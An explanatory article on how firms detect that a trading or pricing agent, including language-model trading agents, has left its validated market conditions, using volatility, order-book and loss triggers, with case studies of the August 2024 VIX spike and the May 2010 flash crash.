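# Market regime shifts as a warning that a trading or pricing agent has left its validated conditions

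## What it means for an agent to leave its validated conditions

A trading agent is a program that decides what to buy and sell and places the orders itself. A pricing agent sets the price at which a business will buy, sell, lend or insure. Firms test both kinds of program before trusting them with money, but the tests cover only certain years, certain assets and price moves up to a certain size. Once the market moves outside those conditions, the firm can no longer use the test results to predict how the agent will behave. Somebody then has to notice the change and take control before the losses grow too large.

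Many recent trading agents run on large language models. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) describes the basic loop, in which a program prompts the model with recent prices, technical indicators and headlines each time a decision is due, then sends the trades in the model's reply to a broker. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) divides the same work into four layers: data perception, reasoning, strategy generation, and execution with control. Older agents do much the same job with a statistical model or fixed rules. For example, a pricing agent for used cars estimates a car's resale price from its age and mileage, subtracts a margin and offers the owner the resulting amount. The firm finds out whether the estimate was right only when it resells the car.

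### What a test on past data establishes

Validation means checking that a model performs as its owner expects and finding its limits. For US banks, the reference text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators. Under this guidance, validators examine a model's design and assumptions and compare its outputs with actual outcomes, for instance by back-testing, which means running the model on past data. Developers may also test it on held-out data and on periods later than those used to build it. Monitoring continues after approval because products, clients and market conditions change. The guidance is not binding, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, so it covers a bank's conventional pricing model but not a language-model trading agent.

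A good back-test can mean very little outside the period it covers. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that manage portfolios, ran five models through the year from June 2025 to June 2026. Over that year, a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index rose 27%. The VIX, which uses option prices to estimate how much the index will move over the coming month, had a median of 17 and stood above 25 on only 7% of days. *CLQT* then tested one agent with parts removed, including its news feed, its economic data and the optimiser that accounts for assets falling together. Returns changed by no more than the noise between repeated runs. *CLQT* concludes that the year could not test these parts, which matter mostly at turning points and in sell-offs, so the result does not show that a firm could do without them. It also found that the agents with the best raw returns had taken the most risk,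 which had not yet led to losses because the market was rising.

Wang's results support the same conclusion over a wider set of conditions. In 91 runs across a rally in 2026, the falling market of 2022 and the crash and rebound of 2020, exposure to the market and to investing styles such as growth accounted for a median 78% of an agent's return. A back-test of these agents therefore mostly measures the market they traded in.

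Adding bad years to the test works less well than it should with language models, because the model may have read about those years in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows of 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for windows after its training data ended. Wang's benchmark therefore also runs each period with company names and dates disguised, which makes recall less likely but still possible.

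Engineers of self-driving cars specify the roads, speeds and weather they designed a system for, and call these its operational design domain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to finance and proposes that an agent outside its assessed domain should halt, refuse or escalate.

The equivalent for a market is the *validated range*, the market conditions under which a firm tested and approved an agent. Hsu and colleagues define their domain mainly by use case, data, customers and jurisdiction, and their example of a boundary is a market-research agent that refuses to handle margin calls. A range of market conditions is harder to write down. A firm could specify large US stocks, a VIX between 10 and 35, and a *bid-ask spread* (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) below 0.1%. Even then, the test may not have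 covered every combination of values within those limits.

### Regime shifts, exits and losses

A *regime* is a period in which the statistical behaviour of a market stays roughly the same, and a *regime shift* is a change from one regime to another. The standard survey, Ang and Timmermann (2011), in *Regime Changes and Financial Markets*, models a return y on day t as

y(t) = μ(s) + φ(s) · y(t−1) + σ(s) · ε(t)

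where s is the regime in force that day, μ sets the average level, φ is the influence of the previous day's return, σ is volatility and ε is random noise. When s changes, all three parameters may change with it. The model also contains a probability that each regime continues to the next day. If a calm regime has a 98% chance of continuing, it lasts 50 days on average. Nobody observes s directly. An analyst can only infer from the returns so far how probable each regime is, and Ang and Timmermann note that the story behind a regime sometimes becomes clear only afterwards.

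They also distinguish regimes that recur, such as calm and turbulent markets, from breaks that put the market in a state it has never been in before. A firm can test an agent on a recurring regime, so the agent may still be within its validated range after a shift into one, but a shift into a new regime takes it outside that range regardless of what the firm tested. Giving the agent several strategies and a mechanism for choosing among them does not help much. Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, point out that the mechanism itself becomes unreliable in a regime absent from training and tends to favour the wrong strategy.

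It is easy to run together a regime shift, an exit from the validated range and a bad outcome, but each can happen without the others:

- **A regime shift alone.** Volatility doubles. The firm tested its agent on equally turbulent months, the agent cuts its positions as it did in the tests, and it ends the month with a small profit.
- **An exit alone.** On a quiet day a firm moves an agent from US stocks, where it tested it, to a market for bets on elections. Neither market has changed and the agent may even make money, but the tests no longer apply. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a live trading benchmark, found almost no correlation between how well models did in US stocks and how well they did on Polymarket, a prediction market.
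- **A bad outcome alone.** The agent loses money in conditions that the tests covered. Chance is enough for this: in Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

An alarm is meant to show that the agent has left its validated conditions, but none of the usual signals measures this directly. Volatility reflects the market regime, and a loss limit is triggered by the agent's losses. An alarm from either one is a *false alarm* if the agent is still within its validated conditions, even if the market has changed or the agent has lost money.

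### Input shift and relationship shift

Markets can leave the validated range in two ways that call for different detectors. In an *input shift*, the data reaching the agent change, but the rule linking those data to the outcome still holds. In a *relationship shift*, the rule changes, though the data may look normal. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software toolkit for checking machine-learning data, formally defines these as covariate shift and concept drift. If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome the model predicts, an input shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), and a relationship shift changes P(Y | X) but not P(X). Real events often mix the two.

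If a trading agent has only processed daily price moves of up to 2%, a week of 6% daily moves is an input shift. The agent's rule may still be right, but nobody has checked it on moves that large. For the used-car agent, an input shift might be many cars arriving with 200,000 miles on them when its training data stopped at 100,000.

Government bonds are a real example of a relationship shift. From 2000 to 2019, they tended to gain when stocks fell, and investors held them as protection. *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs* (Adrian, Kramer and Malik, 2026) dates the change to around the end of 2019. Since then, stocks and bonds have tended to fall together in sharp sell-offs, and models that rely on the old correlation may underestimate risk. An agent that buys bonds to offset a 2% fall in stocks is responding to a familiar input, but its hedge now adds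 to the loss. A pricing agent would face the same kind of shift if fuel prices jumped and a pickup truck of the same age and mileage then sold for 15% less than before.

A detector that examines only the inputs will miss the pickup truck case. It might catch the change in bonds if it tests stock and bond returns jointly, but not if it tests each series separately, a weakness that DataEval's guide notes for all one-variable tests. The firm can also monitor the model's confidence. This method ignores changes that make no difference to the predictions, but it fails when the model is confident and wrong. The surest evidence of a relationship shift is a run of outcomes that contradict the predictions, but the firm has to wait for those outcomes.

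The main signals differ in how long that wait is and in what they miss.

| Signal | What it measures | How fast it updates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility trigger | Size of past price moves (*realised volatility*) or of the future moves that option prices suggest (*implied volatility*) | Seconds to a day | Relationship shifts in a calm market |
| Order-book monitor | Bid-ask spread and *depth*, the quantity of orders waiting near the current price | Milliseconds to seconds | Changes in value that leave trading orderly |
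| Agent's own losses | Money lost against a limit | As fast as the firm can value its positions | Exits that have not yet cost anything |
| Statistical change detector | Difference between recent and reference data | After enough new observations | Changes in quantities it does not track |
| Exception count | Days on which losses exceeded a risk model's forecast | Once a day | Events within the day |
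| Forecast error | Gap between predicted and actual outcomes | Minutes for a trade, months for a house | Errors on outcomes still to come |
| Self-report | The agent's own statement that it is unsure or that conditions are unfamiliar | At each decision | Confident mistakes |

### Whether the alarm comes in time

An alarm is useful only if someone can still act on it. The *detection delay* is the time from a shift to the alarm. The *handover* is the transfer of control from the agent to a person, and it includes the time the person needs to understand what is going on. Together they have to satisfy a simple condition:

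detection delay + handover time < time in which losses reach the limit

Suppose an agent holds a $10 million position, its owner accepts a loss of at most $200,000, and the price starts falling by 1% a minute. The position loses about $100,000 a minute, so it reaches the limit in about two minutes. If the detector needs 90 seconds of data before it raises the alarm, the *lead time* (from the alarm to the limit) is about 30 seconds. Anyone not already looking at the screen seems unlikely to see the alarm, work out what the agent holds and decide what to do in that time.

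Slow markets can fail the same test. Suppose the used-car agent buys $10 million of cars a week and, after a relationship shift, overpays by 2%, losing $200,000 a week. If the cars take six weeks to resell, the firm has committed itself to $1.2 million of losses before the first sale reveals the problem.

Handover time is also hard to measure in advance. Hsu and colleagues write that when an agent works alone and calls a person if it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard, the handoff "is where the risk resides". They cite decades of research on automation, including driving, in which people who supervise a competent system become slow and disengaged and start approving its requests by reflex. A drill with an alert trader will therefore tend to understate the delay in normal operation.

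Much then depends on the *fallback*, which is what the agent does until a person takes over. Cancelling open orders stops new purchases but leaves the existing position in place. If the alarm comes after one minute and the agent immediately sells half its 10 million dollars of stock, the remaining 100,000 dollars of the loss limit lasts about two more minutes instead of one, ignoring the cost of selling quickly. Hsu and colleagues think that an agent with a tested safe state but no human approval may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human.

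Some evidence suggests that language-model agents follow such fallback rules. When Wang added an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks by 30.3 points on average. It made a cut in all six pairs of runs, and its portfolio's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. But the benchmark's software had already labelled the market in the prompt as uncertain or not, so the agent did not have to detect when the fallback was needed.

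### Why most alarms are false

Exits from the validated range are so rare that most alarms are false, even with an accurate *trigger* (a rule that raises an alarm when a measured quantity crosses a threshold). Suppose the market leaves the validated range on one trading day in 500, and a trigger catches 95% of those days but also raises an alarm on 2% of the others. Over 10,000 trading days, it catches 19 of the 20 exits and raises about 200 false alarms on the 9,980 ordinary days. Only 19 of the roughly 219 alarms are real, or fewer than one in eleven.

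This trigger's *average run length*, the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed, is 50 trading days, which may be tolerable. But a firm that applied the same 2% rate to every minute of a 390-minute trading day would get about eight false alarms a day. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but delay detection, and statisticians can calculate this trade-off for some detectors. Asadi and Safabakhsh describe the same problem for agents that switch strategy by regime, where a slow classifier keeps the wrong strategy after a change and a fast one switches back and forth for no reason.

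Stopping an agent without cause costs money, whether the firm does so by choice or under a legal duty. A trading agent misses profitable trades and may leave a hedge half finished, while a pricing agent that stops quoting loses customers to competitors. Staff who have investigated repeated false alarms are also likely to respond more slowly to the next alarm.

The direct trading cost is easier to estimate. Wang's benchmark charges at least 0.05% for each trade, so selling a 10 million dollar position and buying it back costs about 10,000 dollars. The 219 stops in the example would then cost about 2.2 million dollars, and each of the 19 justified stops would have to prevent about 115,000 dollars of losses for the trigger to break even. A trigger with mostly false alarms can therefore still be worth having if the real ones arrive early enough to save that much.

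## August 2024: a volatility index that overstated the alarm

A volatility trigger can use realised volatility, which reacts slowly, or implied volatility, which reacts almost instantly but depends on how dealers quote options. That dependence was a weakness on 5 August 2024, when the VIX passed 65 before the US stock market opened. It had previously reached that level only in the crises of 2008 and 2020. By the close it was back near 39, and the S&P 500 had fallen 3%.

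### The delay in realised volatility

A common estimate of realised volatility updates the variance, which is the square of volatility, once a day:

σ²(t) = λ · σ²(t−1) + (1 − λ) · r²(t)

Here r is the day's return and λ is the decay, the weight given to yesterday's estimate in calculating today's. A common choice for daily data is 0.94.

Suppose daily volatility has been 1% for a long time and jumps to 3%, and the firm has set its trigger at 2%. After n days at the new level, the estimated variance (in squared percentage points) is on average

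9 − 8 · 0.94ⁿ

The variance estimate starts at 1, climbs towards 9, and sets off the alarm when it passes 4, the square of the 2% threshold. It passes 4 once 0.94ⁿ drops below 0.625, which takes 7.6 days, so the alarm comes on about the eighth day. Over those eight days, a $10 million stock position would typically gain or lose about $300,000 a day. A single 3% fall lifts the volatility estimate only from 1% to 1.22%, and a one-day move would have to be about 7.1% to push it past 2% at once.

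A lower decay triggers the alarm sooner, on the third day at 0.80, but makes the variance estimate noisier. If returns follow a normal distribution, the estimate's typical random error rises from about 25% of the true variance to about 47%.

Firms can also measure volatility by the minute. *AgenticAITA* (2026), a trading system made of several language-model agents, checks the price every 60 seconds and activates the agents if the latest move is more than two standard deviations from the norm of the past 30 minutes, or is at least 0.3%. The paper argues for a relative threshold because a fixed one misses events in quiet markets and triggers constantly in volatile ones. It estimates that, under a normal distribution, about 4.6% of checks will be false positives, which would be about 18 in a 390-minute trading day. That may be acceptable for activating an agent, but it is far too many for halting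 one. A more serious problem with using a relative threshold to halt an agent is that after half an hour of large moves, the baseline includes them and the threshold stops triggering, although the agent may still be far outside the conditions that the firm tested. To detect that an agent has left its validated range, the firm needs a fixed limit based on those tests.

Realised volatility does not give early warning with faster data either. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026) includes a volatility trigger among its comparison methods and predicts that the trigger will fire, on average, no earlier than the stress begins, because the stress causes the large price moves.

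The volatility limit may also need a minimum. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) found that volatility affected its agents' results but market direction did not. It advises investors to check what an agent does when volatility falls below the level its rules require.

### How Cboe calculates the VIX

Firms also watch implied volatility because option prices rise as soon as traders expect larger moves. The exchange operator Cboe calculates the VIX about every 15 seconds from options on the S&P 500. A put option is the right to sell the index at a fixed price, the strike, and a call option is the right to buy it. An option is *at the money* if its strike is close to the current index level. A put with a strike far below that level is *out of the money* and pays only after a crash.

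Cboe's *Volatility Index Methodology* (2025) uses two expiry dates about a month away. For each, the variance is

σ² = (2/T) · Σ (ΔKᵢ / Kᵢ²) · e^(RT) · Q(Kᵢ) − (1/T) · (F/K₀ − 1)²

where T is the time to expiry in years, Kᵢ is the strike of option i, ΔKᵢ is the gap between neighbouring strikes, R is the interest rate and Q(Kᵢ) is the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. F is the index level that option prices imply for the expiry date, and K₀ is the nearest strike at or below it, so the last term is a small correction. Cboe averages the two variances, weighting them to match a 30-day horizon, then takes the square root and multiplies by 100.

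Q counts even if nobody trades at that price. Because the formula divides by K², a one-dollar increase in the price of a put with a strike of 3,500 adds about twice as much as the same increase for a put with a strike of 5,000. Cboe uses this weighting because it lets traders reproduce the index with a portfolio of options. John Hiatt of Cboe argued in Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms* that any other weighting would make VIX futures and options less tradable.

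Wide bid-ask spreads can inflate the VIX even on a calm day. In Cboe's sample calculation, where the VIX comes out at 13.93, the put with a strike of 1,370 has a bid of $0.05 and an ask of $0.35, so its midpoint is $0.20. The next put, at 1,375, has a bid of $0.10 and an ask of $0.15, so its midpoint is $0.125. The 1,375 put must be worth at least as much because it gives the right to sell at a higher price, but the 1,370 put adds about 60% more to the index, only because its quote is wider. This distortion is harmless while such puts cost a few cents.

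*Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), shows how the effect grows under stress. Suppose a put has a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15, so its midpoint is 10. If its price rises by 5 cents and the spread stays the same, the quote becomes 10 and 20 and the midpoint 15. If the dealer also widens the spread, to 10 and 30, the midpoint is 20, and half of the increase comes from the wider spread. If instead the bid stays at 5 cents and the dealer raises only the ask, from 15 to 35, the midpoint doubles from 10 to 20, although nobody is offering more for the option. The spread on such a cheap option has little room to widen downwards, because the bid cannot go below zero and Cboe drops options with a zero bid. If every midpoint in the formula doubled, the variance would double too, and a VIX of 20 would become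 about 28.

### 5 August by the clock

Japanese shares fell 12% that day, before US markets opened. Weak US labour-market news had already unsettled traders, who had been closing positions funded with borrowed yen. To see how the VIX then moved, Li and Askanazi (2025) rebuilt the index from option quotes at 15-second intervals in *Demystify the Surge in VIX*, a working paper from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

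At 3:15 a.m. in New York, when the pre-market session began, Cboe broadcast the previous close, which Li and Askanazi give as 23.9. Within 15 seconds the index was at 42. At about 6:26, dealers withdrew their bids for a block of puts, and the calculated value dropped to 34.58, while the last accepted value was 48.34. At 6:38 no put in the later of the two expiries had a bid, so the formula could not produce a value. The index peaked at 65.73 at 8:37. The nearest-expiry VIX futures, contracts on the future level of the index, stayed below 35. Once the stock market opened at 9:30, buyers and sellers of options returned, spreads narrowed, and the VIX dropped within hours.

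Todorov and Vilkov compared that morning with other days in early August. Spreads on the options in the index were up to ten times their usual width. For some far out-of-the-money puts, they exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with about 25% normally. Out-of-the-money puts accounted for about 86% of the spike, but trading in out-of-the-money options was not much heavier than on other mornings. Dealers had already sold many puts over the previous days. Buyers outnumbered sellers, so dealers raised their asks by more than their bids to avoid selling too many more.

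Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury Secretary, had suggested instead that illiquid options entering the formula had inflated the index. Li and Askanazi tested one form of this idea. The lowest strike in the nearer expiry was usually between 2,700 and 2,800 on the Friday, and on the Monday it fell as low as 1,400. When they recalculated the index without the puts below 2,800, it was at most 6 points lower, or about a tenth of its value. Most of the index's rise came from higher midpoints on the other puts. For example, the midpoint of a put with a strike of 3,500 rose from $0.70 on Friday to $50.25 at 8:37 on Monday.

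Both studies describe the same mechanism, but neither estimates how much of the rise would have remained with normal spreads. A rough calculation suggests that much of it would have. If a spread is 80% of the midpoint, the bid is 60% of the midpoint, so a VIX calculated from bids alone would have been about 0.77 times as high (the square root of 0.6), or near 50. Dealers were therefore quoting far higher bids and asks, though for small quantities, and a trigger at 40 would still have fired.

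Cboe argued that a large index move warranted a large VIX move. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street's fear gauge spike 'isn't that surprising' in panicked market* (2024), Mandy Xu of Cboe pointed out that S&P 500 futures were down 4.5% at that moment, equivalent to an annualised volatility of 70. A 4.5% daily move does annualise to about 71% (4.5% times the square root of 252 trading days), but the VIX covers the next 30 days, and a reading of 65.73 corresponds to typical daily moves of about 4.1% for a whole month. Xu also described the episode as a liquidity event with no reason for volatility to stay high. Strategists at Societe Generale gave a better argument for the reading in Bloomberg's *Volatility Pros Say Record VIX Surge on Monday Was a Head Fake*. At 8:37 nobody could rule out that US shares would follow Japan's down by 10% or more, and the strategists said such a fall would have justified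 a VIX above 60.

### A filter that lets rises through

Cboe does filter the index, but only for large drops. It compares each new value with the last accepted one and publishes it at once if it is higher, or if it is lower by less than 0.5 points. If the drop is larger, Cboe repeats the old value for up to five minutes before the market opens and up to two minutes during trading hours. The filter guards against moments when dealers briefly pull their bids and terms drop out of the formula. Li and Askanazi counted 262 pre-market readings on 5 August that had fallen too far to pass, nearly a fifth of the total.

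This filter does the opposite of what a trigger that fires on high readings needs. It lets a mistaken jump through immediately and may delay the correction by five minutes. A firm might try to protect itself by requiring, say, ten readings in a row above 40. But at four readings a minute, the filter can repeat a single high value about 20 times, so all ten readings may be repeats of the same value.

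Cboe has another filter that checks each option's quote and replaces it if the spread is abnormally wide, but Cboe applies this filter only to select indices, and the 2025 VIX methodology does not list it. The filter might not have helped much anyway, because it compares each spread with a moving average of recent spreads. With the settings Cboe gives for one of those indices, a tenfold widening that persisted would count as normal after about two minutes, and on 5 August the spreads stayed wide for hours.

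### What a halt at 40 would have avoided and lost

An agent with a limit of 40 would have stopped at 3:15 a.m., over six hours before the stock market opened. If it traded only during market hours and held nothing overnight, there would have been ample time to hand over to a person, who could have started work at 8:00 and still had 90 minutes to look at the futures, the spreads and the news from Japan. The halt would have cost at most a day's trading profit. For an agent tested in turbulent markets, that could have been considerable, because those willing to trade can earn more when spreads are wide.

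The result is worse for an agent already holding $10 million of S&P 500 shares with a loss limit of $200,000. If the fallback had only cancelled orders, the position would have lost $300,000 by the close, the same as without an alarm. If the fallback had sold everything through futures at about 8:37, when the VIX peaked, it would have locked in a loss of $450,000. Both losses exceed the limit, and selling would have lost $150,000 more than holding until the close.

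Some agents shrink their positions in proportion as the VIX rises, rather than halting at a single level. Such an agent would have cut its holding to 36% of its normal size at the peak and raised it to 61% at the close. It would have sold about a quarter of its normal position near the bottom and bought it back 1.5 points higher, losing about $37,000 before trading costs. The exaggerated peak matters more for this agent than for one with a simple halt, because every extra point on the index leads to more selling.

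Whether the alarm was false depends on the conditions in which the agent had been tested. A firm that had validated its agent for a VIX between 10 and 35 would have been right to stop it, since even the closing value was above that range. The alarm would have been false for an agent tested through March 2020, when the VIX went higher.

### Checking the VIX against another measure

Rob Hocking of Cboe told Global Trading that users should look at several indicators, including VIX futures and versions of the VIX for other time horizons. On 5 August, the obvious ones gave different readings.

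| Measure | Around 8:37 a.m. | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| VIX | 65.73 | About 39 |
| Nearest VIX futures | Below 35 | About 31 |
| At-the-money volatility | Roughly double Friday's level | 28.85 |
| S&P 500, compared with Friday's close | Down 4.5% (futures) | Down 3.0% |

**At-the-money volatility** gives no extra weight to distant puts. *The VIX Index Decomposition* (Tom, 2025), a Cboe paper, puts it at 18.99 on the Friday and 28.85 at Monday's close. On the Friday it was about four-fifths of the VIX, so a VIX limit of 40 corresponds to about 32. At-the-money volatility was below that limit by Monday's close, but at 8:37 it was probably above it, because Li and Askanazi's figures imply that at-the-money options then cost roughly twice as much as on Friday morning. Their spreads had also widened from under a dollar to $50 or more, so this measure was distorted too, though less than the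 VIX.

**VIX futures** reflect actual trades. They rose only about 5 points while the index rose 42, and a rule that required them to pass 35 before a halt would have prevented this one. In March 2020 futures and the index surged together, so the same rule would have allowed a justified halt. But the price of a future depends on where traders expect the VIX to be when the contract expires, which may be weeks away, so it shows whether they expect the stress to last. Futures may barely move during a short shock, and an agent that can reach its loss limit in two minutes needs protection from those shocks too.

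**Waiting for trading hours** gives a better reading, since Todorov and Vilkov recommend treating the pre-market VIX as less informative. An agent that trades only in those hours loses nothing by waiting, but one that trades futures overnight would have kept trading through the whole 4.5% fall without a trigger. The VIX also took some hours to come down after the opening, so a limit of 40 may still have been triggered that morning.

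Any such check reduces false alarms but misses more exits. In the earlier example, a trigger raised about 200 false alarms and 19 real ones over 10,000 days. If a second measure confirmed 30% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, about 60 false alarms and 17 real ones would remain. The share of alarms that are real would rise from one in eleven to more than one in five, but two more exits would be missed. To limit the harm from those misses, a firm could halve the agent's order size on an unconfirmed alarm and halt it fully only on a confirmed one.

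### Volatility triggers in 2025 and 2026

The VIX jumped to the 40s again on 4 April 2025, when new US tariffs sent the S&P 500 down 6%. According to Tom's breakdown of the two spikes, much of the August 2024 increase came from demand for puts that pay in a crash, whereas a similar share of the April 2025 increase came from demand for calls by traders positioning for a rebound. Shares rose 14% over the 30 days after the April spike, and an agent that sold at 40 and stayed out would have missed that gain. The alarm could still have been correct if the firm had never tested the agent on 6% daily moves.

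A VIX limit of 40 would have missed a fall in November 2026 that was about as large as the one in August 2024. UA.News' *US VIX index rises by more than 11 points in a day* reports that the S&P 500 was down 3% during trading on 5 November. The VIX closed at 28.18 that day, up from 16.61 (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Went From 16.61 to 28.18*). It probably rose less than in August 2024 because options dealers faced this fall during normal trading hours rather than before dawn.

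A lower limit would have caught it but would also have fired repeatedly. The VIX was back at 17.49 by 11 November, then at 25.46 on the 17th and 24.56 on the 18th. EconoTimes' *VIX Rises Above 30 as AI Investment Concerns Hit U.S. Tech Stocks* (2026) reports that it reached 30.04 on the 20th, after closing above 28 the day before. A trigger at 25, checked at each close, would have fired at least three separate times in two weeks. Firms can avoid some of these repeated triggers by restarting the agent only when the index falls well below the limit, say to 20, but the reading of 17.49 would still have allowed a restart.

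Setting the limit from historical data does not solve the problem. *Multiplicative Contractions, Additive Recoveries* (2026) puts the 90th percentile of the VIX at 29.1 in monthly data. A limit at that level would, by definition, mark a tenth of those months as stressed, whether or not the firm had tested its agent on them.

Cboe has tried to improve overnight quotes. From 3 August 2026 it set generally tighter spread standards for the main dealers in S&P 500 options outside normal hours and raised the monthly rebate for meeting them from $25,000 to $35,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Cboe Fees Get a Routine Schedule Shuffle*. That may reduce the distortion on an ordinary night, but a dealer who fears a 10% crash may well give up the $35,000 rather than quote a narrow spread.

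More accurate quotes would not help the VIX detect failures that have little to do with volatility. *When Alpha Breaks* (2026) tested whether the VIX could be used to decide when to trust a model that ranks AI-related stocks. On held-out data from 2024, the VIX scored 0.504 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the model's good days from its bad ones. The model failed in 2024 because leadership among those stocks changed, which altered the relationships it relied on. The VIX was high relative to its recent levels during the failure, but it had been just as high in 2023, when the model was at its best, so a VIX limit would have halted the model through both halves of 2023.

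## May 2010: order-book warnings before and during the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what is now called the flash crash. *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2011) shows that the VIX volatility index jumped that day but stayed well below its levels in the 2008–09 financial crisis, so a volatility limit might not have fired for an agent tested through that crisis. The order book gave a clearer warning. More than half of the buy orders in the main stock-index future had disappeared before the plunge began, and less than 1% remained when the market reached its low.

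### What an order-book monitor measures

An exchange's order book lists the orders to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the highest bid for a share is $99.98 and the lowest ask is $100.02. The bid-ask spread is then 4 cents, or 0.04% of the midpoint. If there are bids for 3,000 shares at $99.98 and 5,000 at $99.97, the buy-side depth at the best two prices is 8,000 shares, worth about $800,000.

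*Order-flow imbalance* measures completed trades instead. A trade counts as buying if the buyer accepted a price that a seller had posted, and as selling if the seller accepted a buyer's price. With B for the volume of buying and S for the volume of selling, the imbalance is

(B − S) / (B + S)

so 30,000 contracts of buying against 70,000 of selling give −0.4. Imbalance can change before spread and depth do. Market makers, the firms that post both bids and asks and earn the spread between them, end up holding more and more of whatever everyone else is selling. To limit that position they widen their quotes, offer smaller quantities or stop quoting.

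A spread threshold taken from a firm's tests, like the 0.1% in the earlier example, may give little warning in a very busy market. The E-mini, an S&P 500 future that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), moves in steps of 0.25 index points, which was about 0.02% of its price in 2010. Its spread can stay at one step while the orders behind the best price thin out.

The threshold for depth is usually a fraction of its normal level, which has to be measured for the same time of day. CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* shows that in the tariff sell-off of April 2025, E-mini depth fell further and recovered more slowly in the morning than near the close. Alternatively, a firm can compare depth with the size of its agent's own orders. Selling $10 million of E-minis at once uses up about 0.2% of a buy side worth $6 billion, but 17% of one worth $58 million. A back-test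 that assumes the agent can sell at the quoted price is reasonable in the first case but badly wrong in the second. If the firm capped each order at 1% of visible depth, the agent would have to split a $10 million order once depth fell below $1 billion.

Imbalance has no obvious fixed alarm threshold, so a firm would typically compare each reading with past readings and raise an alarm for, say, the most extreme 1%. It might also require the imbalance to last three minutes, which screens out single large trades but delays detection by three minutes.

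### The afternoon of 6 May

The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The times and amounts below are from the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| Early morning | E-mini buy-side depth is nearly $6 billion |
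| About 1:00 p.m. | The euro starts to fall sharply, and automatic pauses in individual shares on the New York Stock Exchange rise well above average |
| 2:30 | Depth is down 55% to $2.65 billion, and the Dow Jones index is down about 2.5% |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The E-mini falls another 1.7%, and depth drops to about $58 million |
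| 2:45:28 | CME pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling, with prices now rising fast |
| About 3:00 | Most shares trade at normal prices again |

At 2:30 the fund's order was already about one and a half times as large as all the visible buy orders combined. Its selling program did not check for this and was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The fund sold 75,000 contracts this way in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion it had taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using a combination of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

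The program used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, but that afternoon volume stopped being a reliable one. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and hold positions only briefly, bought some of the fund's first contracts and soon began selling them. With few other buyers left, they traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. If volume doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a 9% target rises from 4,500 to 9,000, even if no new investor wants to buy. This was a relationship shift, and a monitor that used volume to measure liquidity would have shown liquidity improving.

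### How much warning depth gave

Depth fell below half of its morning level some time before 2:30. A trigger set at that threshold would therefore have fired at least two minutes before the fund started selling, 11 minutes before the steepest fall began and 15 minutes before CME's pause.

The lead time is shorter for an agent with a loss limit. Suppose it bought $10 million of E-minis at 2:30 and could lose at most $200,000. The Dow was down about 2.5% at 2:30, and the main indices were down over 4% when the steepest fall began at 2:41, so the agent would have lost roughly $150,000 by then. At 0.75% a minute, it would have lost the remaining $50,000 in about 40 seconds. The lead time is therefore 11 to 12 minutes, probably enough for someone at a trading desk to understand the alarm and sell in small pieces while depth is still in the billions. An agent that had held the position since the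 previous day would already have been past its limit at 2:30.

The same rule would have worked less well on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. Its buy-side depth was down only 20% at 2:30 but had fallen to a quarter of its morning level by 2:45:28. A trigger set at half the morning level would have fired between those times. A stricter E-mini trigger, set at a tenth of normal depth, would have fired in the same interval, with less time left and fewer buyers to sell to.

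It is harder to say how often this trigger would fire on ordinary days, because there seems to be no public count of how often E-mini depth halves. A firm would have to count from its own order-book records. For one bad period, CME Group reports that morning depth fell about 27% by 31 March 2025 and a further 68% by 7 April, a total drop of about 77%. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* puts the low point lower still. A trigger set at half depth could therefore have stayed on for days at a time that April.

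Even a depth trigger with fairly frequent false alarms might pay for itself. Suppose depth halves once a month on days without a crash, and the agent sells its $10 million position and buys it back each time. At the earlier estimate of $10,000 a round trip, that costs $120,000 a year. An agent whose loss limit forced it to sell at the low of 6 May would have lost more than $500,000 in under five minutes, so the trigger would roughly break even if it prevented one such loss every four years. Trading in smaller sizes after an alarm would cost less than selling everything.

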